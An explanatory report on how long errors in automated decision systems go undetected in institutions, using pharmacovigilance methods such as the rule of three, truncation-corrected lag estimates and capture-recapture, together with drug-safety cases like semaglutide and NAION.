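# How long AI errors persist in institutions before detection, and what shortens the lag

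## Detection lag and how drug safety monitoring works

Detection lag is the time from when an automated system begins to make an error until someone able to act recognises the error as a fault of the system. Public agencies, banks, hospitals and employers use such systems to make or advise on consequential decisions, meaning those that materially affect a person's money, health, liberty, work, schooling or legal position. Some of these systems learn from data, while others apply rules that a programmer wrote. An AI error here means a wrong decision or output that comes from the system itself or from people relying on it. The same error can affect everyone who fits a certain description until somebody works out what is happening. Drug regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because a drug can harm people for a long time before anyone connects the harm with the drug. Their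 practice, pharmacovigilance, offers methods for measuring the delay and some ideas for shortening it.

### Five dates

Suppose a benefits agency updates its eligibility model on 1 March. From that day the model refuses some people who qualify, nearly all of whom have earnings that change from month to month. In April a caseworker finds two of these refusals odd and overturns them by hand. In June an adviser at a charity sends the agency a written complaint about a third. In October the manager who runs the model reviews refusals overturned on appeal, notices the irregular earnings, and traces the fault to the update. The agency restores the old version in December.

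In the story, the model began to make the error on 1 March, which is the onset. Someone first noticed something in April, the first report arrived in June, people recognized a pattern in October, and the error was corrected in December. Detection lag runs from onset to recognition, which is seven months here. Correction lag runs from recognition until the error stops, which is another two months. Neither includes the time it takes to repair past decisions, and the people whom the model refused between March and December may still be without their money. An agency could switch a model off in an afternoon and then take years to repay anyone.

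The April date is the easiest to lose. The caseworker rightly helped two claimants but left no trace that a later investigator would find. A claimant may also notice a wrong refusal without knowing that a model was involved.

In a variant of this case, the June complaint reaches the manager, who sees at once that the update is to blame but leaves the model running until December. The claimants lose as much as before, but detection now falls in June, and the next six months are correction lag. Detection lag and correction lag need different remedies. An agency that did not know about the error needs better ways of finding out, such as checking a sample of refusals each week. More checking would help little if the agency knew and did nothing. It would need someone with the authority to stop the model, and a deadline or an outside body to make that person use it. Blame also differs, because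 the second agency chose to let the harm continue.

An intermediate case, probably a common one, is a complaint that a clerk files as one claimant's bad luck. The agency has the information, but by the definition above it has not detected the error, because nobody able to act has understood the problem. This may seem lenient toward institutions that ignore complaints, which is a good reason to record the date of the first report as well as the date of recognition. A long gap between the two dates suggests that the institution mishandled warnings, while a long gap before the first report suggests that people either couldn't see the errors or didn't think them worth reporting.

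### Why regulators watch medicines after approval

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2024) defines pharmacovigilance as detecting, assessing, understanding and preventing adverse effects and other problems with medicines. In a 2021 journal commentary, Peter Embi, then head of the Regenstrief Institute, a health research organisation in Indianapolis, proposed the name "algorithmovigilance" for the same work on health care algorithms (summarised in Regenstrief Institute's *Eliminating bias from healthcare AI critical to improve health equity*, 2021). He and three colleagues had already used the word as the title of a panel in December 2019 (Regenstrief Institute, *Algorithmovigilance*, 2019).

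Companies test a medicine on people before a regulator approves it, but these studies miss a lot. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, give two main reasons. The studies generally enrol no more than 3,000 people, and those people differ from the eventual patients, who are often older or younger, have other illnesses, and take other drugs at the same time.

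A piece of arithmetic called the rule of three shows how much the first reason matters. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explains it for surgeons, crediting a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. Suppose each of n people independently runs a risk p of some harm. The chance that none of them suffers it is (1 − p)^n. A larger risk makes a clean result less likely, so one can look for the risk at which a clean result would turn up only 5% of the time:

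(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the approximate 95% upper limit on the risk when no case appears among n people. Eypasch recommends this approximation for n above 30, though it is still close at n = 20, where it gives 15% and the exact answer is 14%.

For a trial of 3,000 people the limit is 1 in 1,000. A trial of that size can come out perfectly clean although the drug harms 1 person in 1,000, and for rarer harms a clean result is what one should expect or nearly so:

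| True risk | Cases expected among 3,000 people | Chance of seeing none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 500 | 6 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3 | 74% |

The figure 3/n is a worst case that the data still allow, and the true risk may be far lower or zero. Eypasch objected to people concluding from small numbers that the risk was low. He calculated upper limits for published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the limits ranged from 4 to 120 per 1,000 operations. Some surgeons had been recommending the technique based on such series.

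Harms that appear only after long treatment are harder to detect before approval because fewer patients have taken the drug for that long. Under an international guideline, medicines meant for long-term use should be tested in 1,000 to 1,500 patients in total, including at least 300 treated for six months and 100 for a year. About 80% of new medicines for chronic use in the EU met those minimums, according to the 2013 analysis *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines*. By the rule of three, a harm that appears only after a year's treatment could affect as many as 3 patients in 100 without showing up among the 100 who took the drug that long.

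The rule also assumes that investigators would recognise a case caused by the drug. If people also get the illness without the drug, one or two cases in a trial don't show that the drug caused it, and the trial has to be large enough to show an excess over the usual number. So the lowest risk a trial can rule out is, if anything, higher than 3/n.

The same arithmetic applies beyond drugs. If the benefits agency had tested its update on 300 old claims and found no wrong refusals, it could have ruled out only error rates above 1 in 100, and only for claimants like those in the sample.

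### From one report to a changed label

A case from Denmark shows what happens after a drug is approved. In the summer of 2024, the country's regulator received its first reports of non-arteritic anterior ischemic optic neuropathy (NAION) in Danish patients taking semaglutide, the active substance in the diabetes and weight-loss medicines Ozempic, Rybelsus and Wegovy. NAION is damage to the optic nerve from reduced blood flow, and it can cause sudden loss of sight, usually in one eye. *PRAC assesses that NAION could be a very rare side effect* (Danish Medicines Agency, 2025) describes the case from the perspective of the regulator that received the reports.

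Patients, carers, doctors and manufacturers can all report an adverse reaction, and they need only suspect that a drug caused it. Drug safety staff call an unsolicited report a spontaneous report. EMA requires a valid report to have at least four elements: an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, an adverse reaction and a suspect medicine. Balendran and colleagues note that a fuller report also gives the dose, the treatment dates, the batch number and whatever else the patient was taking, which helps reviewers judge later whether the drug was responsible.

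The report then joins others in a database, which in Europe is EudraVigilance. On 11 March 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) moved its drug reports into a new Adverse Event Monitoring System, which it is building to also hold reports on devices, food and other products. Drug reports use terms from a standard medical dictionary, so staff can count cases together even when doctors chose different words. Many harms never reach a database, but someone who has never met the patients can compare those that do because they are in one place.

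That person is looking for a signal, which is information from one or more sources that suggests a new possible causal link between a product and a harm, or a new aspect of a known link, and is plausible enough to justify checking. This is close to the wording in EMA's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026), which is based on a definition that *Signals of adverse drug reactions communicated by pharmacovigilance stakeholders* (Sartori, Aronson and Onakpoya, 2020) traces to a systematic review of earlier definitions. A signal can come from a handful of reports, or even one, or from a clinical trial. EMA keeps a list of conditions that are inherently serious and often due to medicines, and its staff give reports of these special attention regardless of the statistics, according to EMA's *Signal management*. FDA reviewers screen new reports every week for drugs the agency approved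 within the last three years, according to *FDA finalizes best practices guide* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

A signal is far from proof that the drug caused the harm, since the patient's illness or another medicine might have caused it. FDA publishes a list of potential signals every quarter, and its *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* warns twice that a drug's presence on the list does not mean the agency has found a causal link.

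The measured detection lag depends on which events mark its start and end. The Danish agency was, in the words of one of its heads of division, "alert to the possibility" from the first reports in 2024, but that was only suspicion. Under the definition used here, the lag ends at recognition, which in a drug case comes closer to the end of the assessment. A researcher who stops at the signal will get a shorter lag from the same events. The starting point can also vary. Sartori and colleagues point out that earlier studies counted from the drug's launch, while they planned to count from the first report of the suspected reaction. Counting from the first report leaves out any earlier period in which patients were harmed but nobody reported it.

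In the EU, the company or regulator that detects a signal first validates it by checking that the evidence supports a closer look. A designated regulator then confirms it. EMA's Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) decides how urgent the signal is, assesses the evidence and recommends what to do. If PRAC asks the manufacturer for more data, the company usually has two months to reply and the committee has 60 days to assess the answer. Regulators log validated signals in a shared tracking tool, and EMA expects every organisation involved to keep an audit trail of its analyses, decisions and reasons. These records make it possible to establish later when an institution first took a concern seriously, which in the invented benefits agency would depend on people's memories and a filed complaint.

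The assessment is mostly about whether the drug caused the harm. For a single patient, a doctor can stop the drug and see whether the problem clears up, or in some cases give it again and see whether it returns. That is not much use with NAION, where the loss of sight may be permanent. Comparing groups of patients can also mislead. Doctors often prescribe insulin late in diabetes, when the risk of a heart attack is already higher, so heart attacks can look like an effect of insulin. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) uses this as an example of confounding by indication. Semaglutide posed the same difficulty, because diabetes and severe overweight are among the known risk factors for NAION.

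The Danish reports could not settle the matter because they did not count the people who took the drug and kept their sight. Two large Danish studies based on health registers could compare users with non-users, and after their publication the Danish agency pressed PRAC for a separate review, although the review formally grew out of a periodic safety report on the drug. When PRAC began it in January 2025, two recent observational studies suggested a raised risk and two others did not, according to EMA's *Meeting highlights from the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) 13-16 January 2025* (2025). By June PRAC had concluded that NAION was a very rare side effect. EMA's *PRAC concludes eye condition NAION is a very rare side effect* (2025) puts the risk in adults with type 2 diabetes who take the drug at roughly double that of people not taking it, or about one extra case for every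 10,000 people treated for a year.

Those two figures imply that about one untreated person in 10,000 would develop NAION in a year. In a trial that gave semaglutide to 3,000 similar people for a year, we would expect 0.6 cases, compared with 0.3 in a placebo group of the same size, which is too small a difference to detect.

At the end of an assessment the regulator may decide that no action is needed, ask for a further study, change the product information, restrict the drug or, in the worst cases, take it off the market. For semaglutide, the outcome was a change to the EU product information, which has listed NAION since 30 September 2025, with an instruction to stop treatment if the condition develops. By early October the Danish agency had 32 reports.

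A new label is a weaker correction than the benefits agency's return to its old model, because people still take semaglutide and a few will still develop NAION. They and their doctors do now know to act on the first symptoms. The date of correction also varies by country. The FDA required a warning about a potential increased risk of NAION on the labels of all drugs in semaglutide's class on 9 November 2026, seventeen months after PRAC published its conclusion (FDA, 2026).

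## How to calculate and estimate detection lag

Before anything goes wrong, an agency can roughly estimate how long a fault would go unrecognised if it is willing to guess how often people notice wrong decisions and complain about them. Estimates based on past errors use real dates but tend to be too short, because only errors already found can be studied, and those found quickly are overrepresented.

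### Waiting for enough reports

Suppose the benefits agency makes N decisions a day and its model gets a fraction p of them wrong. A claimant with a wrong decision notices it with probability q, and a claimant who notices reports it with probability r. On average the agency then receives N·p·q·r reports of real errors a day. If its staff need k reports before they see a fault in the system, and spend d days processing them, the expected detection lag is

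lag = k/(N·p·q·r) + d

Say the agency makes 1,000 decisions a day and p is 0.5%, q is 10% and r is 5%. The model makes five wrong decisions a day. Claimants notice one of these every two days and report one every 40 days. Three reports take 120 days to arrive, and by then the model has made 600 wrong decisions. Processing time adds to the lag, so if a complaint sits in an inbox for a month, the model makes another 150 wrong decisions.

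Three is a plausible value for k, at least by the standards of drug safety. *An algorithm to detect unexpected increases in frequency of reports* (Pinheiro, Candore and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research that put a sensible minimum for routine screening at three to five reports. Caduff-Janosa also gives three in teaching slides from the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, a drug safety centre in Sweden, but each report must be completely documented, have hardly any other possible explanation, and be backed by the result of stopping or restarting the drug. If the agency's staff needed five reports, they would wait 200 days.

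The effect of doubling each quantity, leaving processing time aside, is less obvious than it looks:

| Change | Average wait | Wrong decisions by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 120 days | 600 |
| Twice as many decisions (N) | 60 days | 600 |
| Twice the error rate (p) | 60 days | 600 |
| Twice the chance of noticing (q) | 60 days | 300 |
| Twice the chance of reporting (r) | 60 days | 300 |
| Twice as many reports needed (k) | 240 days | 1,200 |

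The number of wrong decisions made during the wait is k/(q·r), which does not depend on N or p. A rare fault therefore does as much damage as a common one before anyone recognises it, but over a longer time. Better noticing and reporting reduce both the wait and the damage. During processing, however, a busier or less accurate system does more harm per day.

Roux, Thiessard and colleagues used a similar formula to simulate a national pharmacovigilance database in *Spontaneous Reporting System Modelling for Data Mining Methods Evaluation in Pharmacovigilance*. The expected number of reports is the number of patients exposed, times the usual incidence of the illness, times the relative risk (how many times more common the illness is among people on the drug), times the probability that someone reports a case. They capped the reporting probability at 10%, made it higher for serious events and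 recent drugs, and lowered it as reports of the same reaction accumulated. A constant r may be wrong for an agency too, if claimants and advisers complain readily about a new system and later get used to it.

Their version also counts coincidences. With a relative risk of 1.5, two thirds of the cases among patients on the drug would have happened anyway, and doctors may report those too. In *Power and weakness of spontaneous reporting*, Tubert, Bégaud and colleagues (1992) calculated the chance of receiving at least one report of a new drug reaction and the chance of concluding that the link was not a coincidence. Both were generally low, and they inferred that spontaneous reports reveal a new risk only when the drug raises it strongly. The agency also receives misleading reports, because some claimants complain about correct refusals. If only 1 in 1,000 correct decisions draws a complaint,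 the agency gets about one mistaken complaint a day, and the three useful reports arrive over four months among about 120 mistaken ones. Three reports will therefore be enough only if somebody rechecks each complaint and can tell which ones are right.

### How much the wait can vary

The 120 days are an average. If reports arrive independently of one another at a steady rate, the number in any period follows a Poisson distribution. With m reports expected in a period, the chance of receiving fewer than three is

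e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2)

The agency expects 6.3 reports over 252 days, and the formula gives a 5% chance that the third report takes longer than that to arrive. By day 252 the model would have made 1,260 wrong decisions. Half the time the wait would be under 107 days. An agency that plans around the average wait could easily detect the error later than it planned, through chance alone.

In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, but Pinheiro and colleagues at the European Medicines Agency found that monthly report counts in drug safety databases tend to vary more than that. They used the negative binomial distribution instead, which has an extra parameter for the additional spread.

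Clustering can produce such spread. Suppose claimants report errors only through a charity, which sends cases to the agency in batches of three. Reports still average one every 40 days, and the agency still waits 120 days on average, but the wait now depends on when a single batch arrives. Half the time it arrives within 83 days, sooner than before, but one time in twenty the agency waits more than 359 days. Errors that occur in bursts have the same effect, for instance when a fault affects only claims that the agency reassesses at the end of the year. Staff may also count three letters from one adviser as one complaint, which unintentionally raises k.

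Averaging the chance of noticing across different kinds of fault causes a larger mistake. If 19% of affected claimants notice one fault and only 1% notice another, with everything else as before, the average is 10%, for which the formula gives 120 days. The actual waits are 63 days and 1,200 days, which average about 632 days, because a low chance of noticing lengthens the lag far more than a high chance shortens it. It is therefore better to apply the formula to one kind of error at a time, and to take the most care with errors that people can hardly see.

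### Why past errors make the lag look short

Few institutions know q or r, and averaging the lags of past errors instead can underestimate the true lag because it leaves out faults that nobody has found yet. Suppose 100 faults began in different systems exactly 12 months ago, and true lags follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 24 months, which means that an undetected fault has the same chance of being found each month. By now people have found 1 − e^(−12/24), or 39%, of the faults. The average lag of those found is 5.5 months, so a researcher with perfect records of every known fault would report a lag of less than half a year instead of two years.

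Data on errors are right-truncated when an error can enter the collection only after somebody has found it, as in AI incident databases. Statisticians worked on this problem during the AIDS epidemic, when doctors often learned of an infection only after the patient fell ill. *Regression models for right truncated data with applications to AIDS incubation times* (Kalbfleisch and Lawless, 1991) describes lags in which a person enters the data at the second event and investigators work out the date of the first one afterwards. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) gives a COVID-19 example, using people who had died by 5 April 2020. Anyone in that group whose symptoms began on 31 March must have died within five days, however long the disease usually takes to kill.

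Truncation is easy to confuse with censoring. Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, explain that a right-censored case is on file but has not yet reached its end date, whereas a truncated case is missing from the data. An unknown fault is truncated because no one has a record of it. A complaint that the agency has received but not yet answered is censored, and standard survival methods can use the time it has been waiting so far. If an analyst drops the open complaints and averages only the closed ones, the data become truncated.

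### Correcting for the missing lags

The correction starts from the fact that each recorded lag had to be short enough for us to see it. Write f(t) for the probability density of a lag of length t, and F(w) for the probability that a lag is no longer than w. Here w is the observation window, the time from onset to the day of the analysis. An analyst who ignores truncation looks for the distribution that makes the product of all the f(t) as large as possible. The corrected method uses

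f(t)/F(w)

for each error, with that error's own window. In the example, this means finding an exponential distribution whose average, among lags under 12 months, is 5.5 months. The answer is a mean of about 24 months.

Leroy, Dauxois and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases*, brought this method into pharmacovigilance, where the lag of interest runs from the first dose to the reaction. They tested it on simulated reports. In one set-up, the true mean was 20 time units and half of all reactions fell within the longest window. Ignoring truncation gave an estimated mean of about 4, while correcting for it gave almost exactly 20. Samples of 500 reports did no better than samples of 100 when truncation was ignored, because the error didn't come from a shortage of data.

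They then applied both methods to 64 French cases of lymphoma in patients who had taken anti-TNF drugs, which doctors use for rheumatoid arthritis and similar diseases. The longest window was 529 weeks. The results depended heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution:

| Assumed distribution | Mean ignoring truncation | Corrected mean | 95% interval for corrected mean | Share of lags within 529 weeks |
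| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weibull | 135 weeks | 193 weeks | 150 to 432 | 98% |
| Log-logistic | 171 weeks | 567 weeks | 207 to 1.8 trillion | 76% |
| Exponential | 135 weeks | 581 weeks | 264 to 7,528 | 60% |

All three corrected means are longer than the uncorrected ones, so it seems safe to conclude that the correction lengthens the estimate. But the same 64 cases are compatible both with nearly all lymphomas appearing within ten years and with 40% of them appearing after that. The Weibull curve fitted best over the period the data cover.

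The 12-month example shows why the estimates are so unstable. If the true mean is 24 months, the observed average is 5.5 months. If the true mean is 48 months, the observed average is only 5.75, and it approaches 6 as the true mean grows without limit. With 39 known faults, chance alone would commonly move the observed average by half a month. If that puts it above 6, no finite mean fits best and the calculation fails. In simulations by Leroy and colleagues where only a quarter of reactions fell within the longest window, the search for a best fit also failed in 224 of 1,000 samples of 100 reports each.

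### Why no method can see past the window

A better formula would not solve this, because the data lack the necessary information. Suppose we multiply f(t) by a constant for every lag inside the window and move the remaining probability to lags beyond it. F(w) is multiplied by the same constant, so f(t)/F(w) does not change. The recorded lags would therefore look the same whether the 39 known faults were all the faults there are, 39% of the total with the rest due to surface over the next several years, or one in a thousand with the others hidden for decades.

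Seaman and colleagues conclude that without outside information one can estimate only the distribution of lags shorter than the window. Assuming an exponential or Weibull curve gives estimates for longer lags only by extending the curve beyond the observations, and a good fit inside the window is no evidence that the curve holds outside it. They warn in particular of a distribution with two humps, in which some people have much longer delays than the rest, as might happen if ventilators kept some very ill COVID-19 patients alive for a long time. Such a distribution seems at least as likely for errors in automated decisions. People may notice a missing payment within days, while a rejected job applicant may never have a reason to suspect the software.

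Leroy and colleagues' method also assumes that under-reporting is uniform, meaning that late drug reactions are as likely to be reported as early ones. Scholl, van Hunsel and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Time to onset in statistical signal detection revisited* that this is often untrue, because patients and doctors are less likely to connect a complaint with a drug after a long time. If old AI errors are similarly harder to trace to the system that made them, even the corrected estimate of the lag will be too short.

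Growth in the number of systems adds a further bias. Suppose the number of new faults doubles every year, and true lags are again exponential with a mean of 24 months. Recent faults are overrepresented among those found this month because there are more of them, so the average lag is about 10 months. If deployment slowed, the average would rise even if people found faults as quickly as before. Charniga and colleagues therefore advise grouping cases by start date, instead of discovery date, and correcting for truncation. An analyst who compares AI errors found in 2023 with those found in 2026 without accounting for this bias could mistake a change in how many systems are in use for a change in how quickly people find errors.

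### Estimating how many errors are still hidden

The truncated data don't show what share of errors people have found so far, but we can sometimes estimate it from two imperfect searches. The method, capture-recapture, comes from ecology. Biologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose that appeals reveal 40 wrong refusals in a batch, an audit of the same batch reveals 30, and 12 are on both lists. The audit has found 12 of the 40 errors known from appeals, or 30%. If it is equally good at finding the others, its 30 errors are 30% of the total, so the total is

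40 × 30/12 = 100

The two searches together have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 errors, which leaves 42 unfound.

This figure is rough because the overlap is only 12. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives Chapman's version of the formula, which reduces bias in small samples, and the variance of the estimate. For these numbers, Chapman's version gives a total of 97, with an approximate 95% range of 65 to 129. The number of hidden errors could therefore be from about 7 to 71.

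The method is close to useless when people report few errors. In the earlier example, the agency had received three reports by the time its model had made 600 wrong decisions. An audit that caught 30% of those decisions would find 180, which on average would include about one of the three that people had reported. The estimate would be 540 if the audit found one of the three and 270 if it found two. If it found none, there would be no estimate, because the basic formula would divide by zero.

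### When the two searches depend on each other

The calculation works only if being on one list makes an error neither more nor less likely to be on the other. Suppose the appeals office passes ten of its cases to the auditors, who had not found them on their own. The audit list grows to 40 and the overlap to 22. The estimated total is now 40 × 40/22, or about 73, and the estimate of hidden errors drops from 42 to 15, although nobody has found a new error. If auditors instead tend to skip files that are under appeal, the estimated total will be too high. For example, if this reduces the overlap from 12 to 6, the estimated total doubles to 200.

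Positive dependence is probably the more common problem for automated decisions, even when the two offices never communicate. Claimants and auditors will both spot obvious errors, such as a refusal that gets the claimant's age wrong, and both will miss subtle ones. This makes the overlap between the two searches large, so the estimate of how many errors remain is too low. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of deaths at work in Norway, quotes earlier work saying that nobody can directly test whether two sources are independent or whether every case is equally easy to catch.

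A third source allows some checking, and *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three, but this only partly solves the problem. In *Recapture or Precapture?*, Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) looked at users of opiates and crack cocaine in England who appeared in records of drug treatment, arrest or probation. The three lists held 192,551 people. Four statistical models, each allowing for different links between the lists, matched the data perfectly but put the total at 288,000, 373,200, 404,000 and 927,000. An analyst following the usual rules would have chosen the last, which experts considered infeasible. Courts and police refer people to treatment, and when one service has referred a person to another, that person's presence on both lists doesn't help estimate how many people both missed. Jones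 and colleagues conclude that analysts have to choose a model based on knowledge of how the sources are connected. The agency would therefore need to record how each case reached the auditors.

An agency can avoid most of this by drawing the audit at random. A random sample is independent of the appeals, even if the people who appeal are unrepresentative. Doerfler and colleagues also show how to get a more precise estimate from such a sample by counting the correct decisions in it. Say the batch contains 1,000 refusals and auditors read 300. Appeals account for 40 known errors, leaving 960 refusals. The auditors read 288 of those and find 18 wrong, or 6.25%. Applying that rate to all 960 gives 60 errors, and adding the 40 from appeals again gives a total of 100. The approximate range narrows to 77–123.

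*A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022), which proposes the design for disease testing, sets three conditions. The sample must be drawn only after voluntary testing has closed, so that being picked cannot affect who comes forward. Almost everyone picked must agree to be tested, and the test must be free of error. The agency could meet the first condition by waiting until the deadline for appeals has passed. The third is harder to meet, because auditors who apply the same mistaken reading of the law as the model will pass its wrong decisions as correct. The estimated total therefore covers only errors that the auditors can recognise.

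An analyst who counts distinct faults instead of individual decisions can use the result to help estimate lag. Finding 58 of an estimated 100 faults would put F(w) at 58%. Seaman and colleagues say this kind of outside information would fix the scale of the distribution. It would not show whether the other 42 faults will be found next year or in twenty years.

### Dating the onset

All these estimates need a start date, which reports in drug safety databases often lack. *Mavacamten and Systolic Dysfunction in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System*, a study of reports on a heart drug, could use only the 35.4% that gave the date treatment started. An institution that runs an automated system is in a better position, at least in principle, because it can log the date, inputs, output and system version for every decision.

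With such a log, investigators can take a refusal they know is wrong and run the same inputs through earlier versions to find where the answer changes. If there have been 64 versions and the fault has persisted since it first appeared, they need about six runs, because each run can halve the remaining range. This gives the date the faulty version went live. The onset may be a little later, because the model makes no error until a claim of the affected kind arrives. To find the first victim, investigators can run all decisions since that date through a corrected version and look for the earliest one that changes because the fault is gone. This also gives the number of wrong decisions the fault caused, so the agency needs capture-recapture only for faults it hasn't yet identified.

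Replaying old cases through earlier versions of a system can't date an error that didn't come from a change to the system. If a new law on 1 April makes an old rule wrong, every version will give the same answer before and after that date, and the onset is 1 April, when the correct answer changed. Replay also fails if the agency has overwritten the inputs with newer data or if a supplier has withdrawn the old model. If the system's output is partly random, a second run may give a different answer by chance, so investigators have to repeat each case several times. And when the error arose because a caseworker trusted a bad recommendation, replay can recover the recommendation but not what the caseworker would have done without it.

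When the evidence gives only a range of dates for when an error began, the analyst should keep the range. If the logs show correct decisions in January and wrong ones in March, but February is missing, the error began sometime between the last correct decision and the first wrong one. Charniga and colleagues recommend always adjusting for this kind of uncertainty. Their preferred method treats every date in the range as equally likely, which is reasonable for short gaps but less so for long ones.

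## How long drug harms took to be recognised

Nobody knows exactly when a medicine first harmed someone, so researchers measure the delay from a date they can look up, usually the year the drug went on sale or the year of the first report of the reaction. They end the measurement at a public event, such as a published safety signal, a new warning or the drug's withdrawal.

### Drugs taken off the market

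Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, identified prescription medicines that companies or regulators had withdrawn in at least one country, almost all between 1953 and 2013. They found the withdrawals in World Health Organization (WHO) lists, regulators' websites and reference books, then searched the medical literature for the earliest report of the reaction that led to each one.

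| Interval | Median, all 462 drugs (middle half) | Median, drugs launched after 1960 (middle half) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launch to first report | 8 years (2–20) | 4 years (1–10) |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years (1–15) | 3 years (0–8) |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years (6–34) | 10 years (3–19) |

The first two rows don't add up to the third because the median drug differs from row to row. Among drugs launched after 1960, at least a quarter left the market in the same calendar year as the first report, and about a quarter stayed on sale for at least eight more years.

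For 330 of the 462 drugs (71%), the best evidence before withdrawal was still case reports, which are accounts of individual patients, rather than proper studies. The share fell from 85% for drugs launched in the 1950s to 64% for those launched in the 1990s, and was 9 out of 26 for launches from 2000 to 2008. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) cites a survey of 63 suspected reactions that five medical journals had described in 1997. Nobody had evaluated 52 of them in detail, and controlled data supported only three. This helps to explain the delays, but it also shows that a first report proves little when it appears, whereas researchers who date it decades later already know which reaction turned out to matter.

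The 2015 study covers 95 drugs withdrawn because of deaths, the harm one would expect to prompt the fastest withdrawals. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 31 were withdrawn within a year of the first reported death, 12 in the second year, and 38 (47%) after more than two years.

Regulators may know about a harm long before a drug is withdrawn. The first reported death from metamizole, a painkiller, dates from 1952. Norway and Sweden withdrew the drug in 1974, Sweden let it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999, and other countries kept it with a changed label. When the diabetes drug troglitazone caused fatal liver damage, it left the British market, while the American label was changed to require closer monitoring of the liver. Drugs that killed through overdose stayed on sale for an average of 13 years after the first reported death, compared with 4 years for drugs that killed at normal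 doses, perhaps because doctors knew the danger and accepted it. In such cases much of the delay is correction lag, which can't be separated from detection lag using withdrawal dates alone.

Withdrawn drugs are also a small and unusual group. According to Onakpoya and colleagues, they make up under 2% of the drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2011. Most known harms lead to a warning instead of a withdrawal, and a regulator can issue a warning much sooner.

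### Whether earlier reports brought earlier action

First reports of harm came sooner for recently launched drugs, and Onakpoya and colleagues thought better monitoring and reporting were probably the main reason. Right truncation would produce the same pattern, because their study could include a drug launched in 2004 only if its harm was reported and it was withdrawn before their search ended in 2014.

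They also found that drugs whose harms were first reported sooner after launch were not withdrawn any sooner after that report. If that holds generally, an institution that only gets complaints made faster will not necessarily fix errors sooner. Truncation weakens this result too, because the first report and the withdrawal both had to happen between launch and 2014. A drug with a late first report could be in the study only if withdrawal followed fairly soon, which would hide some of any tendency for early reports to lead to early withdrawal.

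They also found that, among drugs launched after 1960, the time from first report to withdrawal did not fall consistently, even though truncation alone should have made it appear to fall. They do mention one sign of improvement. From 1985 onwards, over 80% of withdrawals came within five years of the first report, compared with just over half for the whole set. If 1985 refers to the year of launch, as in their charts, truncation could explain at least part of this difference.

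### From first report to published signal

Signals are far more common than withdrawals, and their dates don't depend on what a regulator later decides. In 2020, when Sartori and colleagues planned their review of signals, nobody had systematically measured the time from a report to a signal. The review covered 2,421 studies. A follow-up analysis used VigiBase, WHO's global database of suspected reactions, to date 4,520 of the signals, all communicated between 1986 and 2020. A signal counted as communicated once it appeared in writing, for example in a journal or committee minutes.

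| Starting point | Median time until communication |
| --- | --- |
| Launch of the drug | 14 to 15 years |
| First report in VigiBase | 9 years |
| Third report in VigiBase | 7 years |
| First year in which the reports were disproportionate | 6 years |

The analysis gives 9 years in its detailed results and 10 in its abstract. "Disproportionate" means that the reaction made up a larger share of the reports on that drug than one would expect from the rest of the database. Only 54% of the signals had become disproportionate by the year of communication, so the rows cover somewhat different signals, and subtracting one row from another gives only a rough estimate of how long each stage took. Even so, the third report seems to have arrived fairly soon after the first, with most of the nine years coming later.

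Analysts calculated the statistic in hindsight, using a method published only in 1998, so it would be unfair to say that regulators ignored a clear warning for six years. The 4,520 signals are also only the ones that somebody eventually took up. *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset* (Kefala, Painter and colleagues, 2026) points out that current methods raise many false alarms, which take regulators time and staff to check. Reviewers had to distinguish the flags that mattered from many that would come to nothing.

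The end date is uncertain too. Sartori and colleagues found that disproportionality studies became more frequent between 2013 and 2019, reaching about 15 a year, and that most came from universities. An academic who runs such an analysis on an old drug may publish a pattern that has been in the database for a decade. A regulator may have examined the pattern years earlier and written nothing that turned up in the review, or may never have looked. Some of these signals may be false, in which case there was no harm to recognise.

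The delay appears to have grown. The median time from first report to communication was 4 or 5 years, depending on the kind of event, for signals communicated up to 2005, and 9 or 10 years for later ones. This may partly reflect the age of the database, which began in 1968, so a signal published in 1990 could have a lag of at most 22 years, and one published in 2020 a lag of up to 52. A larger database is also more likely to contain an early report that had nothing to do with the drug. Analysts could test the effect of age by setting the same maximum lag for both periods, using the first-report years that Oxford University catalogued in May 2026 as *Time to communication and years of first report of signals* (2026).

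### Well-documented reports and serious events

Signals with well-documented reports were communicated much sooner. The follow-up analysis used a completeness score that starts at 1 for a report with full details, such as the patient's age, the dose, the time to onset and the outcome, and falls with each missing item. The median time from first report to communication was 2 to 3 years for signals whose reports averaged above 0.8, compared with 8 to 10 years for signals with less complete reports.

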